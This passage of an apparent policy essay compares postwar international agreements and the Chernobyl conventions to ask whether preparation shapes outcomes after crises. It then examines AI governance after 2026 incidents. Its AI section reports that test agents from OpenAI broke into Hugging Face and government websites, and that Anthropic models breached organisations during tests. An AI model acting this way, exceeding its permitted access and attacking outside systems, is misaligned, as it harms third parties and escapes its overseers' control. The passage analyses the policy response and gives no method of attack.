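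Suppose Britain bought $100 million more from the United States than it sold there. Under Keynes's plan, the Clearing Union would have moved that sum, in a new international currency called bancor, from Britain's account to America's. The United States could have spent its bancor in other member countries but could not have refused to accept it, and the Union would have taxed countries that built up large surpluses. Overdrafts could have totalled $25–30 billion, and since the United States expected to be the main exporter after the war, it might have supplied most of that on credit. Under White's plan, members would have paid fixed subscriptions into a fund, and Britain would have borrowed from it. Once the fund had lent out the American subscription, the United States would have owed nothing more.

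The final agreement was much closer to White's plan. Members paid subscriptions, there was no new currency, and deficit countries had to do most of the adjusting. The American subscription was $2.75 billion, roughly a tenth of the overdrafts Keynes had proposed. Britain did win more freedom to change its exchange rate.

The strong preparation claim cannot explain this result, because both plans were ready and each had a government behind it. If anything, Keynes was better prepared, since he had started earlier and was much better known.

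### What decided between White and Keynes

Ikenberry thinks American power is enough to explain why the postwar economy was open rather than divided into blocs, since Britain had no affordable alternative to cooperation. But an open economy could have taken several forms. The State Department under Cordell Hull wanted something close to nineteenth-century free trade. When Keynes went to Washington in the summer of 1941 to negotiate the terms of American wartime aid, he clashed with the State Department over Britain's preferential tariffs within its empire.

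The talks advanced only after officials in the two treasuries shifted them from trade to money. Economists on both sides had drawn similar lessons from the 1930s and agreed that international rules should leave governments free to pursue full employment. Ikenberry argues that this agreement among experts gave politicians a middle way between free trade and closed blocs. Free traders, economic planners and internationalists could all find something in it to support.

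This account convincingly explains why the State Department's approach lost, but it is less helpful on the choice between White and Keynes, who belonged to the same circle of experts and disagreed mainly about who would bear the cost. The British gave way on that question in September 1943, when they stopped asking creditor countries to accept unlimited liability. Lionel Robbins, one of the British economists involved, later wrote that they had recognised its "political unacceptability", presumably to the American Congress. Keynes's plan suited Britain, which expected to borrow, but the agreement needed money from the United States, which expected to lend and was better served by White's plan.

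Even the agreement among experts depended partly on who held power. New York bankers and the economist John Williams had their own proposals, including an extension of a 1936 agreement on the main currencies. Morgenthau distrusted bankers and recruited economists who shared the New Deal's preference for planning, so specialists with more traditional plans had little influence. An observer in 1942 who knew of every plan in circulation, including theirs, would also have had to know whom Morgenthau listened to in order to predict which would succeed.

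Both plans are also doubtful examples of preparation in the strict sense, because Keynes and White wrote them during the war that made their adoption possible. The ideas were older, however. The political scientist John Odell, in a comment published with Ikenberry's chapter, notes that Keynes had set out his international proposals fairly clearly by April 1933, but governments did not take them up at the London Economic Conference that summer. Odell thinks that a sound proposal has "a competitive edge" when the political agenda suddenly changes. That seems right, but both Keynes and White had that edge in 1943.

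### Getting the agreement through Congress

The United States still had to approve what its negotiators had signed. In March 1945 the chairman of the House Banking Committee told Morgenthau that most of the committee's members opposed the bill. The Roosevelt administration had included members of Congress, among them leading Republicans, in its delegation to Bretton Woods because it remembered that the Senate had rejected the Treaty of Versailles.

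According to Odell, the Treasury now hired a public relations specialist and campaigned across the country. Its staff helped journalists write supportive articles, one of them titled "Bretton Woods or World War III". A retailers' federation sent letters to 1.8 million shops. Morgenthau also accepted small amendments in return for votes, and by summer more than two-thirds of each house had voted for the bill. The campaign, the amendments and the votes had little to do with how well White had designed the fund.

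Few people in London were enthusiastic. L. S. Pressnell, a British historian who also commented on the chapter, writes that Keynes himself spent months after the conference wondering whether Britain should accept the agreement. One of its articles seemed to limit Britain's right to restrict payments in sterling more than he had realised. The government avoided a separate debate in Parliament, which approved the agreement in December 1945 together with an American credit of $3.75 billion that Britain badly needed.

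The exchange-rate system did not work fully until the main European currencies became convertible at the end of 1958, and it broke down after President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold in August 1971. The Fund still exists, and the United States still has enough votes to block changes to its founding rules.

### Atomic energy: a plan written after the shock

Before August 1945 hardly anyone could prepare a public plan for controlling nuclear weapons, because the bomb was secret. Two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, urged international control in a September 1944 memorandum, but only in outline. That year the physicist Niels Bohr tried to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready, but they refused.

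The detailed plan came after Hiroshima. According to Acheson's covering letter in the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed the committee responsible for the plan on 7 January 1946. Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired it, and Bush and Conant were members. A group of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power authority, did most of the work. The group included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. Acheson sent the report to Byrnes on 17 March, less than ten weeks after the appointment.

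The consultants explain in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that the United States had already committed itself to seeking international control of atomic energy, so they did not have to decide whether to pursue it. They called their work "a preliminary study". They concluded that a ban enforced by inspectors would be too weak, since the same mines and factories could supply both power stations and bombs. They proposed an international authority that would own the uranium and run the dangerous plants, leaving safer work to individual countries. If a government seized a plant on its territory, other countries would know at once and have time to respond before it could build a bomb.

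President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations, which he did on 14 June 1946. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto them. A US Department of Energy history page describes these terms as totally unacceptable to the Soviet Union. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied with a proposal to outlaw the possession, production and use of nuclear weapons, which would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before any system of control existed. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working.

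Baruch's changes to the plan were short, but they turned a scheme that relied on early warning into one that relied on punishment. They also removed the veto over punishment, and the veto was the Soviet Union's main protection in a body where it had few allies. EBSCO's reference entry on the plan understates the changes when it describes them as slight.

Baruch also negotiated stiffly. *Time* reported that he treated almost any suggested change as an outrage, and that when he demanded an immediate vote, most of the twelve countries on the UN's Atomic Energy Commission opposed him. He then made his first concession. The commission also had to report to the Security Council by 31 December, as Gromyko noted in a telegram to Moscow that month (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946).

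On 30 December the commission adopted the report, including the ban on vetoes, by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a New York Herald Tribune article reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto the plan. According to another Department of Energy history, the plan was a dead letter by early 1947, though debate continued into 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

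Stalin would probably have refused the plan even if Baruch had left the veto alone. The original version already required international ownership of Soviet uranium and gave foreign officials access to Soviet territory, and in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. In Soifer's terms, the bomb seems to have loosened constraints much less in Moscow than in Washington, where officials were willing to consider giving up their monopoly.

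Since no worked-out plan existed before the shock, the case cannot directly refute the strong preparation claim. But it weakens one common argument for preparing, that there will be no time to write a plan once a crisis has begun. A small group with expert knowledge wrote a serious plan in ten weeks, as Grey's committee had done with the Reform Bill. Finding terms that both Washington and Moscow would accept was harder, and two years of debate did not produce them.

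### The trade charter and its stopgap

The trade negotiators began with much the same advantages as the monetary experts. British and American officials agreed on principles in Washington in the autumn of 1943, based largely on proposals by the British economist James Meade. Pressnell reports that politicians on both sides soon retreated under pressure from farmers and other interests. The Americans published new proposals in 1945, and governments then worked through several drafts of a charter for an International Trade Organization, with negotiations lasting eighteen months by Deese's count. In March 1948, 53 governments signed the final text in Havana.

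The Havana Charter covered employment, economic development, foreign investment, cartels and agreements on raw materials as well as tariffs, and it provided for an organisation with an eighteen-member executive board. When Truman sent it to Congress, he said its two purposes were to set a code of conduct for world trade and to create an agency to help implement it (Truman Library, 1949).

By then it was 28 April 1949, more than a year after the conference, and his administration had put the Marshall Plan and other measures first. Protectionists disliked the charter because it would lower tariffs. Business groups that favoured freer trade disliked the exceptions that other countries had won. These had helped to secure signatures in Havana, but they seemed to let everyone but the United States escape the rules. Toye's *The International Trade Organization* gives domestic opposition as the main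 reason Truman gave up seeking approval by the end of 1950. The charter never came into force.

Meanwhile a more modest agreement was already in operation. Twenty-three governments had negotiated tariff cuts in Geneva in 1947 and did not want to wait for the charter before applying them. They took the chapter on commercial policy from the draft charter, made some additions and called it the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). According to the U.S. Department of State, they used a Protocol of Provisional Application to bring it into force quickly. *More GATT Negotiating History* (2017) describes GATT as a temporary agreement whose tariff cuts the new trade organisation was to absorb. But the drafters allowed for the possibility that the organisation would never exist.

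GATT avoided the obstacles that stopped the charter. In 1945 Congress had renewed a law that let the president cut tariffs by up to half through trade agreements, so Truman could join without another vote. The protocol also let governments keep existing laws that conflicted with many of the new rules. Eight countries began to apply the agreement on 1 January 1948.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lasted until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, and members carried its text over into the new organisation's rules. Until then, its staff formally belonged to an interim commission that governments had set up in Havana to prepare for the International Trade Organization. Like the French constitutional laws of 1875, the agreement was a stopgap that lasted far longer than most of its drafters expected, probably because each round of tariff cuts gave exporters more to lose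 if it ended.

The charter was the better-prepared plan, but it lost to GATT, which governments had assembled to fill a gap of a year or two. GATT was itself made of prepared text, which shows how useful an existing draft can be. But preparation does not explain why governments kept one chapter and lost the others. Congress had already delegated power over tariffs to the president, but not power over cartels or foreign investment.

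### Five months after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose the accident, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986), and by then workers at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away had detected the fallout. The anger that followed made governments willing to accept duties they had left voluntary.

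The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote and supervise the peaceful use of nuclear energy, acted quickly. On 21 May 1986 its board asked for two draft agreements, one on reporting accidents and one on helping countries that suffer them. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on both texts by 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted them on 26 September. The agreement on reporting came into force a month later and the one on assistance in February 1987.

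Much of the work was already done. Watanabe, in *Multilateral conventions*, traces it to an IAEA assistance plan of 1959. Four Nordic countries signed an agreement with the agency in 1963, and the agency circulated model treaties in 1967. In 1982 it asked governments whether they could cope with a major radiation accident alone, and 44 of the 56 that answered said they might need help, according to the US government's audit office (GAO 1985).

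Expert groups then wrote two sets of guidelines. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) were meant as a model for treaties between countries and as terms that two governments could "readily" agree on during an emergency. The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) dealt with warnings between neighbours. At a meeting in 1984, Soviet experts helped write the second set, which defined the kind of accident that the Soviet Union failed to report promptly in 1986.

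The board told the 1986 drafters to take both documents into account (IAEA Bulletin, 1986), and they evidently did. The table compares the 1985 guidelines with the notification convention.

| Point | Guidelines of 1985 | Convention of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| What to report | A possible or actual release that might cross or has crossed a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | A likely or actual release that may cross or has crossed a border, with the same words about significance |
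| Who is covered | Neighbouring countries that choose to make an arrangement | Every country that joins, with the IAEA passing on warnings |
| Details to send | Seven kinds, including the weather and the results of monitoring | Eight kinds, most of them the same |
| Confidentiality | Recipients should keep the information confidential | Recipients may use it freely unless the sender gave it in confidence |
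| Joint planning and exercises | Recommended | Not required |

The assistance convention follows its model at least as closely. It covers nearly the same subjects in nearly the same order. Under both texts, the country that asks for help keeps overall control, while the helpers' leader directs their staff and equipment. One change favours poorer countries. Under the guidelines, the country receiving help was expected to pay for it unless the two sides agreed otherwise, but under the convention helpers should consider the needs of developing countries before charging.

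The drafters in Vienna adapted existing guidelines, much as Catalano had adapted existing court procedures for Article 177. Their biggest change was to turn guidelines that governments could ignore into legal obligations for any country that joined. Chernobyl accounts for that change, since the wording had been available for more than a year without binding any government.

### What the conventions left out

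The notification convention applies to any nuclear reactor, including military ones, but its list of facilities does not include weapons. Governments may choose to report other accidents. After many countries objected, the five recognised nuclear powers promised to disclose weapons accidents that seemed likely to affect a neighbour, as the Los Angeles Times reported, but they did not accept a binding duty.

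The nuclear powers preferred the narrower rule, although they could have copied a broader one already in use. The IAEA Bulletin describes agreements that France, a nuclear power, had signed with Switzerland in 1979 and West Germany in 1981. These covered any event that might send radiation across the border, with an exception only for military secrets.

The convention also lacks a measurable threshold. The 1985 experts had suggested that a government warn its neighbour whenever a plant raised the alarm and its emergency planning zone crossed the border. That test would not have helped Sweden, because such zones extend tens of kilometres at most. But the drafters dropped it without replacing it, so the country where an accident happens has to judge whether it matters to others. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern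 Urals. Russia denied any accident there, and no government reported one. The levels in Europe were too low to be dangerous, so the convention may not have required a report, but nobody could force Russia to explain why it had not made one.

Countries can also opt out of the procedures for settling disputes. An IAEA list of reservations shows that Bulgaria did so on the day it signed. Neither convention makes a government pay for damage its reactors cause abroad. Watanabe reports that by March 1987 the IAEA's committee on liability regarded a global treaty on that question as a longer-term possibility. The conventions also set no safety standards for reactors. Governments adopted a separate treaty on nuclear safety in 1994, eight years after the accident.

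Both conventions are still in force, and the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* page lists 136 parties to the first. They have lasted because they require little of their members and few governments would gain anything by leaving.

### What preparation explains

The table lists the trade charter and GATT separately because one failed and the other lasted.

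| Plan | What existed before the shock | What loosened constraints | Who chose | What governments adopted | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bretton Woods | Keynes's ideas of 1933; both full plans date from the war | Depression and war | Two treasuries, then Congress and Parliament | An agreement close to White's plan | Exchange-rate system until 1971; the Fund still exists |
| Atomic energy | Secret outlines only | The atomic bomb | The American and Soviet governments | Nothing | Dead by early 1947 |
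| Havana Charter | Earlier trade agreements; the principles of 1943 date from the war | Depression and war | 53 governments, then Congress | A text that never came into force | Abandoned in 1950 |
| GATT | The same, since it came from the draft charter | Depression and war | 23 governments, using powers they already had | A provisional agreement | 1948 to 1995 |
| Nuclear conventions | Guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | The Chernobyl accident | Experts from 62 countries, then the IAEA's members | Two conventions | In force since 1986 and 1987 |

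The strong preparation claim fails in these cases. At Bretton Woods two plans were ready, so an observer would have had to know who was paying to predict which would win. In trade, governments adopted one chapter of the more complete plan instead of the whole. A weaker claim, that whatever governments adopt draws on some earlier work, is true of every success in the table. But the earlier work also contained the ideas that lost, so this claim can't predict which ideas governments will adopt.

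The weak claim, that preparation makes options available, does better, but it understates the effect. Preparation also shaped the wording of what governments adopted. The reporting rule of 1986 is very close to the one experts had written in 1984, and much of GATT came directly from the draft charter. People who care about the details of a future agreement therefore have a good reason to work on them early.

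Preparation probably also made agreement quicker in 1986, mainly because experts from many of the countries involved had argued over similar terms a few years earlier and knew what the others would refuse. Drafting was the easier task, and the Acheson–Lilienthal report had taken only ten weeks to write from little more than outlines. It was harder to get experts from 62 countries to accept the same text in less than four weeks. By comparison with the 1986 agreement, a convention on protecting nuclear material from theft took years. Governments recognised in 1975 that one was possible, but they adopted it only in 1979. It came into force in February 1987, more than seven years later, with no comparable disaster to hurry it along.

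Preparation does not explain which option governments selected or whether legislators ratified it. American money gave White's plan an advantage, and the nuclear powers kept weapons out of the notification convention although broader wording existed. The invented calculation about a new agency treated the government's choice as one step, but at Bretton Woods and Havana negotiators chose a text and legislators then had to approve it. If a plan has a 50% chance at each of these two steps, it has a 25% chance of passing both.

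Several of these plans differed at the second step. Morgenthau spent months winning votes for Bretton Woods, while Truman let the trade charter wait for a year. GATT's drafters avoided the need for a vote in Congress, and the 1986 drafters let each nuclear convention take effect once three countries had accepted it. A group preparing a plan can work on this step in advance, but experts on the subject may lack the necessary knowledge of legislatures and of the powers governments already hold.

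In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) use Chernobyl and other crises to argue that governments should have treaty texts ready before an AI disaster. They also think that governance after a crisis works best when it can build on existing institutions and expertise. Chernobyl fits both points, but we can't tell from it whether the prepared guidelines or the existing agency mattered more. The guidelines might have achieved very little without the agency that produced them, which already had a board able to call a meeting within weeks, member states used to negotiating there and a current list of whom to contact in each country in a nuclear emergency.

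The comparison has other limits. Bretton Woods, the atomic plan and the trade charter all followed the same war, depended on the same dominant country and involved some of the same officials, so they are closer to one test than to three. All four cases also involved a famous plan. Historians have less reason to write about crises in which nobody had anything to propose, and without those crises for comparison, it is hard to say how much worse unprepared governments do.

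The most serious problem is that governments tend to prepare what they already partly agree on. Few objected in principle to warning a neighbour about a reactor accident, which may be why experts could write guidelines on it in 1984 and 62 countries could accept a treaty on it in 1986. If so, low stakes would explain both the guidelines and the quick agreement, and the guidelines would have contributed less to the agreement than the dates suggest. Reactor safety standards and liability were more contentious, so less agreed text existed and progress took longer. The French agreements of 1979 and 1981 help a little with this problem, because they supplied ready wording on a subject where the stakes were high, and the nuclear powers did not use it.

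## Whether the AI incidents of 2026 opened a critical juncture

Some writers had called AI a critical juncture before the incidents of summer 2026. In *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, Nagar and Eaves (2026) apply Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the Black Death to AI and conclude that it "will certainly present another critical juncture." They expect it to magnify existing differences between countries, as the plague did. AI affects many sectors in different ways, it changes faster than law does, a few countries control most of the computing power, and governments disagree about what kind of problem it is. Nagar and Eaves expect institutions to diverge further the faster AI improves and the more concentrated it is. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that people choose the direction a technology takes, and that who benefits depends on who has the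 power to choose.

Nagar and Eaves make the claim about several kinds of institution, including universities, payment systems and government agencies that test AI. Each could go through an opening at a different time, or never. Their most precise example concerns social media. A 2024 study found that American platforms removed deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos) when someone reported them as copyright infringement, but left them up when the complaint was about privacy, because only copyright law forced the platforms to act. China had adopted rules against deepfakes in 2022. The example shows that earlier laws affect how a country responds to AI, but it does not identify a period when the choice of rules was unusually open.

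The general claim that AI is a critical juncture also fits poorly with the requirement that a juncture be short. *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a Council on Foreign Relations collection by McGuire, Duffy and colleagues, describes AI as entering a decisive phase. But one contributor, Jessica Brandt, argues that competition between the United States and China over AI is not decided at a single moment. If a technology changes institutions steadily over decades, its effect looks more like the slow build-up to a tipping point than like a critical juncture. AI may loosen constraints on many institutions, but anyone who calls it a critical juncture still has to say for which institution and when.

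### The incidents and the pauses

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report of August 2026. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated independently and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

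Anadolu Agency then reported in July 2026 that models made by Anthropic, a rival company, had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Both companies then held back some of their work. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios, and Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had suspended some riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press linked that pause to agents that had probed American government websites. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned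 for October.

The pauses are better evidence of an opening than the headlines are, because a company that stops training loses time to its rivals. But they are evidence only about companies. Each of the other institutions needs its own test, and much of what governments did after the attack was already under way before it.

| Institution | Under way before 11 July 2026 | New by early December 2026 | Verdict |
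|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' own safety rules | Joint voluntary promises of 2023 and 2024; chief executives' proposals for outside testing | Training pauses and the White House accord | Probably a critical juncture, still open |
| US federal law | A House draft with compulsory audits; an executive order on reviewing models | A revised bill and new majorities in Congress | Too early to say |
| US state law | Laws in several states | Newly elected governors and legislators | Gradual change |
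| US–China relations | An agreement to hold talks on AI | A promised channel for incidents | Gradual change |
| Global bodies | The UN panel and dialogue; China's proposed organisation | The Chinese-led organisation | Gradual change |

### Companies' own safety rules

AI companies decide for themselves how to test a model and when to release it. Competition usually discourages strict rules, because a company that slows down alone falls behind. That pressure seems to have eased in August and September, when OpenAI and Anthropic accepted delays. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint set of promises at the White House.

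The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the companies promised four layers of oversight: they would monitor models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in outside auditors, and have an independent board committee enforce any repairs. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding."

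These layers closely resemble how large American companies already check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee. Familiarity may have helped six rivals agree. But financial auditing is backed by law, and in 2002 Congress created a board to inspect the auditors. The accord has no equivalent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this kind of gap a loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though her company sells AI assessments and so she has an interest in the answer.

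More developed plans were available. Three chief executives published proposals over five weeks in June and July, beginning well before the attack. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) compares them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models, with legal authority to block releases and fine companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted companies to submit models to an industry-funded body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards and make access to the technology depend on meeting them.

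The accord included outside assessment but left out the power to block releases, the common body and the international forum. To predict this, an observer would have needed to know not only which proposals were available in July but also that Trump, who had repeatedly rejected broad federal legislation, preferred what he called "tremendous self-policing." The outcome fits the weak preparation claim, since outside testing was a familiar option by September, but it counts against the strong one.

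The accord had not lapsed by early December. Officials met the signatories on 3 December and announced dates for the first steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January.

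So far little else sustains the accord. Audit firms will want to keep the new business, and directors may find it awkward to ignore a critical report they have read. The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, might pursue a company that broke a public promise. But none of this would stop a company from choosing a lenient auditor.

The period since July has probably been a critical juncture for these rules. A few executives and officials could have chosen much stronger rules or none, and they are still deciding what an independent audit involves. If the promises lapse in 2027, this will have been a near miss. A sceptic could object that executives can rewrite company policies in any week, without a crisis, so a promise made in September matters no more than one made in June. This may turn out to be right, because rules that are easy to adopt can often be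 dropped just as easily. Several of the same companies had already made joint voluntary safety promises at the White House in July 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. But the accord adds board committees and outside auditors of the companies' controls to those promises, and this time two of the companies had already paused some of their training.

### Federal and state law

A federal law normally needs the agreement of both houses of Congress and the president, and the incidents did not change the president's position. In June, before the attack, Trump had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before release. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the September accord as an apparent shift towards lighter regulation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026)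 reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. But the December milestones are still voluntary.

Congress also already had a plan. On 4 June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would also require audits of four leading AI companies twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The two representatives introduced a bill called the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The draft was seven weeks old by then, so the attack can explain at most the bill's timing and some of its changes from the draft.

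The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on these developers in transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

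The midterm elections came between those two versions and probably loosened constraints more than the attack did. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44. It cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But the poll combined the two issues, and a voter angry about a nearby data centre may care little about agents that hack websites.

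Even with these majorities, Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. With every member voting, that means 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. The new Congress does not meet until January, and some incoming committee leaders are already resisting a special panel on AI because it would reduce their own authority.

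Officials are also trying to apply older laws to AI, which Mahoney and Thelen would call conversion. The FTC is investigating several AI companies, and a federal task force is considering whether existing liability laws cover harm caused by AI. Baker Botts links increased regulatory pressure to the summer's breaches. But Axios reported in September that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the incidents may have strengthened the investigation without starting it.

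It is too early to say whether 2026 was a critical juncture for federal law, but there is a good case that it was a near miss. In September company leaders were asking for rules and public concern was rising, and Trump responded with an accord that needed no vote. If the new Congress passes nothing, historians may conclude that the accord closed the opening. But the election has given supporters of regulation another chance, and they already have a bill.

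State law has changed more gradually. A California law of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Connecticut passed a broad AI law this year despite industry opposition. But in May, Colorado replaced its 2024 law with one that removed many safety and testing requirements, according to a privacy group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). All these decisions came before the attack.

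The federal government has tried to restrain state AI regulation since at least 2025. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and in July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement that some of these laws conflict with federal rules. None of these attempts produced a statute.

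The next dispute is over audits. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding audit requirements for the developers it covers, but under the November revision, stricter state requirements would remain in force. State audit laws could therefore influence federal law before Congress acts. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports one advocate's proposal that Congress identify the strongest state protections and match them nationally. The order of events would then matter, as it did for American health insurance, because companies that had already arranged audits for one state would have less reason to resist a national rule.

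Utah may offer an unusually clear test of whether the incidents changed anything. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House told the state's Senate leader it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on advanced AI, which then died. The bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, plans to try again. If a similar bill passes in 2027 with the same party and president in office, it will be more plausible than it is now that the incidents made a difference. The comparison is harder elsewhere because Democrats gained full control of six more states in November, which could itself turn gradual lawmaking into a sudden burst next year.

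### The United States and China

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, can start or stop official talks largely without anyone else's consent, and they had agreed before the attack to talk about AI. On 14 May, during a summit in Beijing, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced plans for a protocol on best practices. He said it would keep advanced models away from "non-state actors" (Avcioglu, *US can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). Five days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement to talk, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

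Xi's visit to Washington ended on 25 September with two further agreements (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The dialogue continued what they had begun in May, but the channel may partly have been a response to the summer's incidents. OpenAI's agents had shown that a company's software could attack outside systems without any government ordering it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, warns that if such an attack occurred between China and the United States, it is unclear how either could assure the other that it was not deliberate.

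Progress since then has been slow. In mid-November Bessent still described establishing the channel as a goal of the talks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The governments also had not made clear what counts as an incident or who would answer a call.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the meeting included this. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

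The dialogue depends heavily on the present state of relations. The two leaders expect to meet in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent has said that Washington can discuss AI because it is ahead, a reason that would disappear if China caught up. The dialogue could become more durable once it has a working channel, because both sides would then have staff and procedures for it, and closing it would send an alarming signal.

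So far this looks like gradual change, because it added a new subject to an agreement to talk made a few months earlier. The hotline between Washington and Moscow supports the case for a juncture. The two governments agreed to set it up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and rivals may need a fright before they build such channels. If the AI channel comes into use, the summer's attacks may look more important than the May agreement.

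### Global bodies

The incidents contributed least to the creation of the global bodies. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of forty experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, after governments had promised both in 2024. The panel assesses research but does not set rules, and the dialogue is where governments discuss rules. The General Assembly had already scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

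China had proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization a year before it was created, so it was not a response to the attack, though a historian who knew only that both events happened in July 2026 might easily assume it was. According to Görgen, China and 28 other countries created the organisation at the start of a conference that opened in Shanghai on 17 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack the day before, and OpenAI had not yet found that its agents were responsible.

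A global body with real power over advanced AI would need both the United States and China, which Nagar and Eaves say together have over 80 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance. At a summit of Pacific countries in November, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Michael Horowitz, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, had predicted that the administration's approach would make large binding agreements unlikely in 2026. The incidents do not seem to have weakened US opposition.

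AI governance has therefore changed gradually, with new bodies forming alongside older ones. That judgement could still prove wrong for the Chinese-led organisation, because its members are choosing its first rules while few governments have anything to lose by changing them. If it gains money, staff and loyal members while the UN bodies only report and discuss, governments that later want a stronger institution may have to build on it. The founders of the World Health Organization faced a similar problem in 1946, when an existing health bureau for the Americas was too well established to absorb. If the Chinese-led organisation becomes that hard to replace, July 2026 will have been a critical juncture for global AI governance, though not one that the attack on Hugging Face helped to open.

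## What preparing for an AI crisis could achieve

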